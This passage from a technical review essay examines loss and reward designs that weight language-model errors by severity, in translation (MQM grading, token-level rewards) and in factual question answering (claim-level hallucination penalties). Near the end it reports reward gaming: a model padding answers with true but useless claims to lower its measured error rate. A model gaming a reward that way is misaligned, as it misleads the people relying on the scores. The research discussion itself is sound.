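Because these weights change with the model, the earlier formula does not apply, but we can still work out which probabilities minimize each loss. Suppose there are two possible next words, and "not" is right 10% of the time. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest on average when the model gives "not" a probability of about 31%. Dynamic fine-tuning pushes the probability of "not" to zero, because its updates are the same as those for the loss $1 - p$, the chance that a sampled token is wrong, which is lowest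 when the model always chooses the most common word. It is in effect minimum risk training with the same penalty for every wrong token, and it loses the calibrated probabilities in the same way.

Dynamic fine-tuning nevertheless worked well on mathematics. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, dynamic fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by confidence reinforces a model's existing predictions, which does not help it learn new facts.

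In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared the standard loss with $1-p$ and found that the better loss depends on how familiar the task is. They measured familiarity by the average probability of the reference tokens before fine-tuning. The puzzles in the table use lettering drawn from text characters.

| Task | Model | Average probability beforehand | Accuracy, standard loss | Accuracy, $1-p$ |
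|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medical questions | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5 7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In medicine, the two losses did about equally well across four models, but that average may hide an important difference. If a model gives the correct dose of an uncommon drug a probability of 1%, weighting by confidence nearly removes that dose from the training signal, even though getting it wrong could be dangerous.

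A low probability can also mean that the reference word is one of several good choices. Yu and colleagues give the example of "essentially", which could just as well be "basically", and contrast it with a wrong digit in a final answer. Their method ranks all tokens by the model's probabilities and compares the reference token's rank with the average rank of a token sampled from the model. If the reference token ranks second, their basic formula gives it a weight of 1.23 when the expected rank is 1.1, meaning that the model gave another token almost all the probability, and 0.76 when the expected rank is 20.

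They tested the weights by inserting irrelevant tokens into training text. About 26% of the inserted tokens ranked in the top tenth by weight, compared with 40% for a method based on probability alone and 55% for one based on uncertainty. Training on mathematics with their method also carried over better to a set of school science questions, with 53.6% accuracy compared with 42.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 26.5% for dynamic fine-tuning.

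Of these confidence-based weights, this one comes closest to measuring how much an error matters, since it distinguishes a replaceable adverb from a wrong result, but only where the model puts most of its probability on a single answer. If the model gives "stop" and "keep" almost equal probability, the expected rank is about 1.5 and the weight on the second choice falls to 1.09. The loss has no information about whether competing words are synonyms or opposites.

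### Weights from human judgement

In *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important*, Choshen, Shifman and Abend (2022) asked crowd workers in the United States to rate, from 1 to 100, how much the mistakes in about 58,000 sentences bothered them. Most of the sentences came from essays by learners of English. The researchers then used a linear regression to estimate how much each type of error contributed to the ratings.

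How much an error mattered did not follow how common it was. Errors in articles and other determiners are very common, but several kinds ranked low for annoyance. Verb errors, spelling errors and unnecessary words ranked among the most annoying. The standard loss puts the emphasis in the wrong place because it gives more total weight to common errors.

In an initial experiment, the researchers weighted the tokens in each corrected span by the importance of the error. The system improved more on important errors than on others, "although not by a large margin". They gave no figures, so the result is weak evidence for or against weighting by importance.

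The ratings also measure annoyance rather than harm. Missing words ranked low. A sentence that has lost its "not" can still be grammatical, and a rater who doesn't know what the writer meant has no reason to be bothered by it. To judge harm, raters would need to know the intended meaning and what a reader might do with the sentence.

### Does extra weight on unknown facts teach guessing?

Suppose a developer did have good estimates of harm and gave a large weight to the doses of uncommon drugs. The model wouldn't know many of these doses. A common worry is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess, because every training example rewards it for answering, even when it has no basis for the answer.

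Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, examined this with simple questions, such as the capital of a country. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

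To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to countries. Some names were built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others were random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. Names that were part real and part code caused intermediate amounts of forgetting. The researchers conclude that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar names. If the damage came only from learning to answer without knowledge, realistic names and codes should have caused it equally.

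This makes guessing an unlikely explanation for the forgetting. But the study counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so it did not measure whether the model became more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer.

Kaplan and colleagues did not test loss weights either, but in their theory, forgetting increases with the learning rate and with the similarity between new and old names. A large weight on a fact enlarges the updates for that fact much as a higher learning rate would, so it may make the model forget more facts about similar names. Many drug names resemble one another, so extra weight on the dose of one drug might make the model forget what it knows about another.

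They found that self-distillation reduced forgetting from 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This method adds a penalty to the loss for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a frozen earlier copy, much like the penalty in RLHF. Keeping the parameters close to their earlier values did not have this effect. A developer who puts heavy weights on rare facts would have good reason to use self-distillation.

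### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, take the opposite approach and remove the examples with the highest loss. They argue that likelihood training is too sensitive to bad references because $-\ln p$ has no upper limit. A few references to which the model assigns almost no probability can therefore strongly influence what it learns.

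They studied news headlines, using a standard dataset for training summarizers in which the input is the opening of an article and the reference is its real headline. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts that the input did not. For example, one input described a new Microsoft operating system, and the headline added that it would arrive on Thursday. A model that learns to reproduce such headlines has to learn to make up details. The headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 had added facts.

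Loss truncation first trains the model normally, because early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad. It then tracks recent losses and skips every example whose loss is above a cutoff, set to exclude the highest fifth, for example. Human raters judged the resulting summaries more accurate than those from the comparison systems, and about as accurate as the real headlines.

Li, Qiu and colleagues got a similar benefit in mathematics by skipping individual tokens. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 38.2% on average when they ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, and 22.7% when they trained it on all tokens.

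Truncation reduces invented details without needing a measure of harm, but it relies on high loss indicating a bad reference. That was usually true in the headline data, where a person or program could check each reference against its article. When a model is learning facts from text alone, high loss may only mean that it has not learned the fact yet. A warning that contradicts the usual advice, such as an instruction not to take a common painkiller with a particular drug, has a high loss because it is unexpected, so truncation could remove it along with the invented details.

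## Does telling a translation model how severe its errors are improve it?

Translation is the best task for testing whether telling a model how severe its errors are improves it, because professionals have already marked the errors in tens of thousands of machine translations and graded their severity. Most of these annotations come from WMT, a yearly conference that runs competitions for translation systems. Researchers collected the annotations to rank the systems, and some researchers have since used them for training.

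### How professionals grade errors

The grading scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set out the version now standard in research. A professional translator reads the whole document, highlights each error in the translation, and gives it a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes in translation or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral remarks are matters of taste. The weights below add up to a penalty for each segment, usually a sentence.

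| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (too garbled to mark individual errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so the penalty never exceeds 25. In English–German news from 2020, the best human translation averaged 0.75 points per segment and the best machine translation averaged 2.02.

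Freitag and colleagues set the weights without measuring harm. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They dropped a third grade, critical, because its definition often depends on context. A reversed warning on a medicine label therefore gets 5 points, the same as a serious grammatical mistake or five awkward phrases.

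### Penalizing the wrong words directly

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, fine-tuned translation models on these annotations. Their method, Training with Annotations, uses translations by other systems and treats each word according to where the errors are. Correct words before the first error get the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Correct words after it get no loss at all, because they continue a text that the model should not have started. Each marked error gets an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the model gives the error less probability:

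$$L_{\text{span}} = -|w| \ln\left(1 - p_{\text{span}}\right), \qquad p_{\text{span}} = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

Here $|w|$ is the MQM weight of the error, except that a non-translation counts 5 instead of 25, and $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability of the whole marked passage given the words before it. This loss acts on the wrong words, whereas the token weights in the previous section could only multiply the loss on the right answer. It can therefore penalize a reversed warning five times as strongly as an awkward phrase.

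The formula penalizes the passage as a whole because some of the words in it may be reasonable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the right translation is "a blessing in adversity", but a system wrote "a blessing in disguise". Suppose the model splits "disguise" into the tokens "dis" and "guise" and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. A separate unlikelihood loss for each token would push its score down in proportion to its probability, so "guise" would get about twice the push of "dis". But "guise" is almost the only sensible way to continue once "dis" is there. With the joint loss, the push on a token's score is

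$$|w| \,\frac{p_{\text{span}}}{1 - p_{\text{span}}}\,(1 - p_t)$$

For a minor error, that is 0.49 for "dis" and 0.01 for "guise", so nearly all of the correction goes to the token where the translation went wrong.

For a single-token error, the push is its weight times its probability. A major error the model would make 1% of the time gets a push of 0.05, a tenth of the push on a minor error it would make half the time. That is reasonable for a model that is about to make many small mistakes, but a rare, dangerous error has little influence on training, even with its higher weight.

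Like token weights, severity weights can lose their effect as training continues. If the annotators agree and there is always a correct alternative, the total loss is lowest when the model gives every marked error zero probability, whatever its severity. In that case, the weights only affect which errors the model unlearns first.

A missing word is harder to penalize than a wrong one. If a translation drops the "not" from a warning, the output may contain no wrong word to mark. In MQM, annotators can mark the omission in the source text instead, but a loss computed only on the words of the translation cannot use that mark.

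### What the error marks added

Zhang and colleagues started from a model with 602 million parameters, trained on 296 million sentence pairs. They fine-tuned it on about 28,000 annotated translations from English to German and trained a second model on 31,000 from Chinese to English. Marked errors made up 11% of the tokens in the German translations and 14% in the English ones. For comparison, they ran supervised fine-tuning on the same translations without the error marks. They also ran DPO on pairs of translations of the same text, using the one with the lower total penalty as the preferred translation.

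| Training | English–German, MetricX error | English–German, COMET | Chinese–English, MetricX error | Chinese–English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |

Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for COMET. On English to German, Training with Annotations scores clearly best on both metrics. On Chinese to English, DPO scores as well as Training with Annotations on MetricX but far below ordinary fine-tuning on COMET. Nobody checked these translations by hand, so we don't know which metric is right. MetricX, unlike the COMET version, was trained on the same annotations that Zhang and colleagues used, so it might favor methods that use them.

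The researchers tried seven ways of building the pairs for DPO, so its weak result on German doesn't seem to be due to a lack of effort. When the preferred translation was always a human one, the MetricX error rose to between 5.5 and 6.3, worse than before any fine-tuning. They suggest that DPO is poor at identifying which words made one translation better than the other. DPO also doesn't account for the size of the difference in penalties.

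A much simpler use of the annotations did nearly as well. When human translations were also available, the researchers threw out every machine translation with an error in it and ran ordinary fine-tuning on the rest. On English to German, this filtering gave a MetricX error of 2.95, compared with 3.16 for fine-tuning on everything and 2.88 for Training with Annotations. On Chinese to English, the figures were 4.00, 4.09 and 3.97. Filtering achieved about three quarters of the improvement using only whether a translation had an error, not where the error was or how severe.

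Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, this time without the human translations.

| Training | English–German, MetricX error | Chinese–English, MetricX error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all tokens | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Skipping the marked errors | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Penalizing the marked errors by severity | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Also skipping correct words after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

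For English-to-German translation, about 60% of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from skipping the words after the first error, a step that doesn't use error severity. For Chinese to English, that step had no effect, and most of the improvement came from skipping the errors themselves. The researchers do not explain the difference.

Training uses severity only in the step that penalizes errors, which accounts for 26% of the improvement on German and 20% on Chinese. The researchers did not train a version that penalized every error equally, so some or all of that gain may come from penalizing errors at all, rather than from weighting them by severity. Severity weighting can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the total improvement, and possibly none, unless equal penalties would have made the model worse.

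Changing the form of the penalty had a larger effect. Replacing the unlikelihood loss with $\ln p_{\text{span}}$ raised the MetricX error from 2.94 to 3.48 on German and from 4.09 to 4.73 on Chinese. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an improbable error even less probable. The unlikelihood loss flattens out near zero, so the model can learn other things.

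### A reward for each word

Training with Annotations uses other systems' mistakes, which the model itself might not make. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) instead trains models on their own outputs. People cannot annotate every new output during training, so the paper uses XCOMET, a neural metric that labels each token of a translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error.

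A table called a severity map turns each label into a reward. The model then learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Each word gets its own reward, instead of the usual single reward for the whole translation, so the model can learn that one word was wrong without also learning to avoid the good words around it.

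Ramos and colleagues tried five severity maps on English-to-French translation with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and scored the results with COMET22, a later version of COMET. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 86.01.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores severity | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
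| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Gentle | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gentle reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the gentle map beat supervised fine-tuning. The standard MQM weights did not help and scored only 0.1 points more than the map that ignores severity.

Ramos and colleagues conclude that severity information helps if the steps between rewards are gradual. But the maps also differ in how much more they penalize severe errors than minor ones. The penalty for an error is the difference between its reward and the reward for a correct word. Under the gentle map, the penalty is 4 for a minor error, 6 for a major one and 7 for a critical one, so a critical error is only 1.75 times as bad as a minor one. Under the MQM map, it is 25 times as bad. The gentle map, which was the most successful, is therefore closer in this respect to the map that ignores severity than to the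 MQM map.

The maps also differ in sign, and under the gentle map even a critical error earns a positive reward. Rewards for individual words add up, so positive rewards favor longer translations and negative ones favor shorter ones, although PPO's limit on each update may reduce this effect. The reversed gentle map has equally gradual steps but negative rewards, and it did no better than supervised fine-tuning. The reversed MQM map has no negative rewards and did worst of all, so positive signs are not enough either.

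A fairer test, which the researchers did not run, would use a map that keeps the reward of 8 for correct words and gives every error the same reward, such as 3. If that map also scored about 87, severity would not explain the gain.

False alarms may be one reason the MQM weights failed. If XCOMET labels a correct word as a critical error, the MQM map gives the word a penalty of 25, while the gentle map only reduces its reward from 8 to 1. Large differences between severities can do more harm than good when the detector is unreliable.

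With every map, the chrF score fell from about 68 to about 60, but with the gentle map, BLEU rose from 45.6 to 46.6 on the same translations. This is hard to explain. Both metrics measure overlap with the reference, so they rarely diverge this much. The researchers suggest that training on words may reduce accuracy in characters. The chrF score dropped similarly on French to English but did not drop on English to German.

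In their main experiments, Ramos and colleagues used the gentle map and compared it with a single XCOMET reward for the whole translation. On English–German texts from WMT's 2024 competition, Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, scored 72.2 on COMET22 after supervised fine-tuning. Whole-translation rewards raised the score to 72.7, while a reward for each word raised it to 74.7. Two other models also did best with a reward for each word.

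People were less convinced. Two professional translators scored 200 translations of fairly short English–German texts from 0 to 100.

| Translation | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Preference fine-tuning (a variant of DPO) | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| One reward per translation | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| One reward per word | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

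Both kinds of reward did better than supervised fine-tuning, though a reward for each word was no better than one for the whole translation. But on a second set of 200 texts, chosen to include longer ones, translations from word-level training averaged 82.6, which was 2.3 points higher than those from sentence-level training. The advantage was larger for longer texts, as expected, because a single score for a long passage gives little indication of which words were wrong.

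This comparison is also about location more than severity. Two ninths of XCOMET's score for a whole translation comes from the graded errors it finds, which are weighted 1, 5 or 10 (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023), so both kinds of training had some information about severity.

### Locating errors and grading them

On the evidence so far, most of the traceable improvement comes from knowing where the errors are. In the German experiment by Zhang and colleagues, choosing which words to learn from accounts for about three quarters of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Location is not always enough, because in the French experiment the map that ignores severity brought no improvement. But the standard severity weights brought none either, and the gentle map could have succeeded because of its signs or its scale.

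Grading errors by severity could still be useful in a way these experiments would miss. A model that makes fewer major errors but more minor ones might get about the same average score as before, yet be much safer to use. Neither team counted major errors before and after training, so we don't know whether severity weights reduced them.

### Can programs find the errors?

A model that learns from its own outputs needs an automatic error detector. Researchers usually measure detectors by precision, the share of flagged text that human annotators also marked, and recall, the share of human marks that the detector found. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on translations by their own base model and found a precision of 14%, a recall of 29% and an F1 score of 19%. Annotators had left about six of every seven flagged characters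 unmarked, so training on such labels would mostly penalize text that they considered correct.

Fine-tuning a detector on human annotations has not solved the problem. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), Juraska, Domhan and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters on several years of MQM data. Its average F1 score on the 2024 competition was 20.3%, about the same as the 20.5% of the largest XCOMET model. On Japanese to Chinese, the model did worse after this training than before it. The researchers attribute this partly to annotators' habits, which vary a lot between years and languages. Cohere reports in *North Small Translate* (2026) that a detector trained only on human labels was barely better than the baseline, so the company used labels from a strong language model instead.

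Newer models are better, although the results depend on the test. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professional annotators. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested several frontier models on 600 English–Russian translations newly annotated by three expert linguists. The human scores in the table show how well annotators agreed with one another. The two studies match errors differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

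| Study and test | Detector | F1, detector | F1, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaghout and colleagues, WMT 2023 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 43% |
| Almaghout and colleagues, WMT 2025 | Qwen3.5-397B | 18% | 43% |
| Popov and colleagues, English–Russian | XCOMET-XXL | 24.3% | 45.5% |
| Popov and colleagues, English–Russian | Three frontier models combined | 52.1% | 45.5% |

In the English–Russian test, the combined system agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another, at about a twentieth of the cost of a human annotation. A single model, GPT-5.4, also did slightly better than the experts when it had good instructions and examples. The quality of the examples mattered, since in an earlier test with GPT-5.2, examples from ordinary WMT annotations produced worse results than no examples.

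Detectors also do best on the errors that matter most. The combined system found 82% of the severe errors that an expert had marked, while another expert found 65%. In the 2023 test, three of the four models that Almaghout and colleagues examined had F1 scores of 41% to 43% on major errors, close to the human score of 45%. On minor errors they scored only 12% to 17%, compared with 33% for people. A detector that misses awkward phrases but catches reversed meanings would be good enough for training aimed at consequential mistakes.

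The XCOMET model that Ramos and colleagues used was probably not that good at detecting errors. On the English–Russian test, even the largest version found only a third of the severe errors. XCOMET did much better on artificial errors. When Guerreiro and colleagues inserted mistakes into translations that had none according to the metric, it missed at most 5% of the altered negations and about 3% of the wrong numbers, which earlier COMET models often overlooked. Its training data also included artificial errors, and real ones are evidently harder to find. Repeating the severity experiment with a frontier model as the detector could give a clearer answer, but each reward would take much more computation.

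Automatic scorers still miss some serious errors, including translations into the wrong language or dialect. In the 2025 competition, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators gave them a score of zero, as the instructions required. The language models that Almaghout and colleagues tested had the same instructions but consistently gave these translations high scores. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in neural metrics used to select the best of many candidate translations. About 150 of the 3,277 selected translations were in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian in place of Kazakh. A model trained with such scores as rewards could learn to answer in the wrong language.

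*Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) reports that an untuned language model tends to exaggerate severity when it labels translation errors. In one case it marked a long, literal but correct phrase as a single major error, where a human annotator had marked two minor ones. After training on error labels that MBR decoding had chosen from its own suggestions, with no human labels, the model graded the phrase as minor.

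Human marks are incomplete as well. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that ordinary WMT annotators had caught only 21% of the errors that highly skilled translators found in a more careful review. Training with Annotations treats words before the first marked error as correct, so it would teach the model to repeat any mistakes that annotators had missed there.

### Newer kinds of feedback

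Recent work has continued to make feedback more detailed, though not always by grading errors. *PAMT* (2026) trains translation models that reason in steps before they answer. It rewards each step by how much more predictable the step makes the reference translation, and divides that reward equally among the step's tokens. This method doesn't need an error detector. But because the reward depends on predictability and not on the consequences of a mistake, a step that determines the tone of a text could receive as much reward as one that determines a dose.

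Developers can also show a model its likely errors without any training. Kanojia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to correct translations and measured what share of the source's details, such as numbers, the translations preserved. The share fell from 86.3% before editing to 83.9% when GPT-5.5 was given the translations' quality scores, and to 83.4% when it was also given the errors XCOMET had flagged. The researchers explain that flagging a number encourages the model to change it even when it is right. When they told GPT-5.5 that the scores were unreliable and asked for as few changes as possible, the share rose to 91.1%.

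## Do penalties aimed at individual false claims make language models more truthful?

In the translation experiments, marking which words were wrong produced the largest gains. Developers can do the same for a model that answers questions or gives advice, but a program then has to check each factual claim against documents or search results instead of a source sentence.

The idea of penalizing individual false claims goes back to fine-grained RLHF, which Zeqiu Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Ordinary RLHF gives a whole answer one score. Fine-grained RLHF used separate reward models for irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information, and scored factual errors sentence by sentence, so the model could learn which sentence was wrong.

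In recent systems, a language model first splits an answer into claims that can be checked separately. For example, "Revenue was 5.2 billion yuan in 2024, down 11.4%" contains two claims. A checker then decides whether the evidence supports each claim, and a program turns these verdicts into rewards, either for the whole answer or for the tokens responsible for each verdict.

Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Like minimum word error rate training, GRPO samples several outputs and compares each one's score with the average, but it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the output more or less likely, and by how much. In basic GRPO, every token in an output has the same advantage, so penalizing one wrong figure also makes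 the correct statements around it less likely.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, measured how much correct text such a penalty would affect. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from FinLLM-Eval, a financial test that requires answers to agree with supplied evidence. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, meaning they made claims the evidence did not support. But 94.7% of the groups of eight answers included at least one answer with a hallucination.

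### Balancing the penalty

BALTO (Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization) uses a larger Qwen model as a checker, which extracts the claims and compares them with the evidence. When a claim is false, the checker is meant to mark only the tokens that make it false. If the percentage is wrong in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it marks "11.4%" and leaves the rest of the claim neutral. Text that makes no checkable claim is also neutral, and tokens in supported claims count as faithful.

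If an answer has $N^-$ hallucinated tokens and $N^+$ faithful ones, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } t \text{ is hallucinated} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if } t \text{ is faithful} \\ 0 & \text{if } t \text{ is neutral} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer has 4 hallucinated tokens, 40 faithful ones and 100 neutral ones. Each hallucinated token gets −1, each faithful token gets +0.1 and each neutral token gets 0, so the penalties and rewards both total 4 and cancel out. As with the severity maps in translation, penalties alone would favor shorter answers, and fixed rewards would favor longer ones. The balance is meant to remove both incentives. If an answer has no hallucinations, every token gets 0, so padding it with safe claims doesn't increase the reward.

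BALTO's formula has no term for severity, so it tests locating errors but not grading them by severity. A wrong company name that takes six tokens gets six times the total penalty of a wrong digit that takes one, even if the digit would mislead an investor more.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, BALTO's updates are less noisy than those from a whole-answer reward if $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If exactly 2.77% of every answer were hallucinated, this condition would hold for answers of up to about 325 tokens. Longer answers could still benefit, but the proof does not cover them.

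### Results on financial questions

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval. An answer is faithful if it contains no hallucination. Informativeness measures how well the new answers preserve the information in the original model's answers. The combined score is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness.

| Training | Faithful answers | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
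| None | 34.6% | 100% by definition | 34.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.1% | 70.7% | 34.0 |
| DPO | 41.4% | 60.2% | 24.9 |
| Whole-answer reward, all or nothing | 90.2% | 39.1% | 35.3 |
| Whole-answer reward, share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 59.4% | 82.0% | 48.7 |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |

FSPO, by Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng, starts from a whole-answer reward and adjusts it token by token according to whether each step of the answer is faithful. It preserved the most information of any trained model but left many more hallucinations.

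Locating the errors added little to faithfulness. An all-or-nothing reward for the whole answer raised faithfulness from 34.6% to 90.2%, and BALTO, which locates the errors, added only 2.3 points. But locating them did help the model keep more of its content. Informativeness was 57.9% with BALTO, compared with 39.1% with the all-or-nothing reward, which fits the argument for token-level penalties.

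Supervised fine-tuning and DPO did much worse than the other methods, but they learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, while the others kept sampling and checking new answers. So the comparison doesn't show that preferences are a worse signal than claim checks.

BALTO had the highest faithfulness on all three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, with both Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, though, the loss of information often outweighed the gain:

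| Benchmark (Qwen3-4B) | Faithful, before | Faithful, BALTO | Informativeness, BALTO | Combined, before | Combined, BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 80.3% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 80.3 | 95.2 |
| RAGTruth | 62.2% | 94.0% | 56.7% | 62.2 | 53.3 |
| FinLLM-Eval | 57.1% | 88.7% | 42.1% | 57.1 | 37.3 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the original model has the better combined score. The measure is tilted toward that model because informativeness is judged against its own answers. The score also counts losing a tenth of the information as equal to losing a tenth of the faithful answers. An investor who acts on every figure might be more willing to give up that information for more faithful answers than someone who checks each figure anyway.

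Faithfulness also differs from truth. ConFiQA gives the model passages with altered facts, and a faithful answer repeats the altered facts. Training for faithfulness makes a model follow its documents, so its answers can be only as accurate as those documents.

The faithfulness scores appear to come from the same checker that supplied the training rewards, but results from a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, offer some reassurance. It compared BALTO's answers on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval with those of the other reinforcement learning methods. The other methods won less than half the time in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-4B on financial questions, where the version rewarded for the share of correct claims won 57.7% of the time.

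### Precise labels matter

Li and colleagues also changed parts of BALTO one at a time, again with Qwen3-8B on financial questions.

| Change | Faithful answers | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| Penalize the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| No reward for faithful tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Fixed reward of 1 for faithful tokens | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |
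| Miss 20% of hallucinated tokens | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| Mislabel 20% of faithful tokens as hallucinated | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Penalizing whole claims made the answers less faithful and less informative. If "11.4%" is the only mistake in a sentence about revenue, a penalty on the whole claim also teaches the model to avoid mentioning revenue. The fixed reward failed because there are so many faithful tokens. In the example above, their rewards would total 40 points, ten times the penalty for the errors.

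Li and colleagues conclude that wrongly flagging correct text does more damage than missing errors, but their two tests change very different numbers of labels. In the example answer, missing 20% of the hallucinated tokens removes about one label. Mislabeling 20% of the faithful tokens adds eight wrong labels to the four right ones, so two thirds of the penalties would fall on correct text.

The real checker is more accurate than that. In a human review of 90 samples, 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it detected 92.4% of the hallucinations present. Still, almost one in five flagged claims was a false alarm, so steep severity weights could have the same problem as the MQM weights in translation.

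### Padding an answer to lower its error rate

A model rewarded for its share of correct claims can raise its score by adding true but useless ones. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, its hallucination rate is 20%. Adding ten true but useless claims lowers the rate to 10% without removing either false claim. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this "redundancy-induced dilution" in *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical language model. A strict penalty for false claims can instead push a model towards short answers that may contain little information.

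Rewarding a model for accuracy can lead it to include irrelevant facts, even when its answers become more accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, and the answers also became more detailed. But they won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. When a reward for relevance was added, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate rose to 54.4%.

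Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, faced a similar conflict when training a customer support agent for a company's referral program. They had transcripts of human operators' replies, a natural source of references for likelihood training. But about a quarter of the factual claims in those replies lacked full support in the sources available to the agent, often because operators had used customer records that the agent could not access. Training on these replies would teach the agent to make up details, as with the headlines that Kang and Hashimoto studied.

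Instead, they used the replies as a list of points to cover, keeping only the claims they could verify. They tried several rewards. "Need addressed" is the share of outcomes that a judge considered relevant to what the customer wanted.

| Reward | Answers with hallucinations | Need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Both, as an F1 score | 32.5% | 68.3% |

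The core of their final reward is $p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$, where $p$ is the share of claims with support and $c$ is the coverage of verified points. An answer scores 0.3 if all its claims have support but it covers none of the points, and 0.5 if it covers every point but only half its claims have support. Any reward that counts both support and coverage has to weigh false information against missing information, even if nobody has stated the relative weights.

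### Giving core medical claims more weight

To prevent padding, Dou and colleagues group claims that mean the same thing, keep one from each group and give it a weight. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

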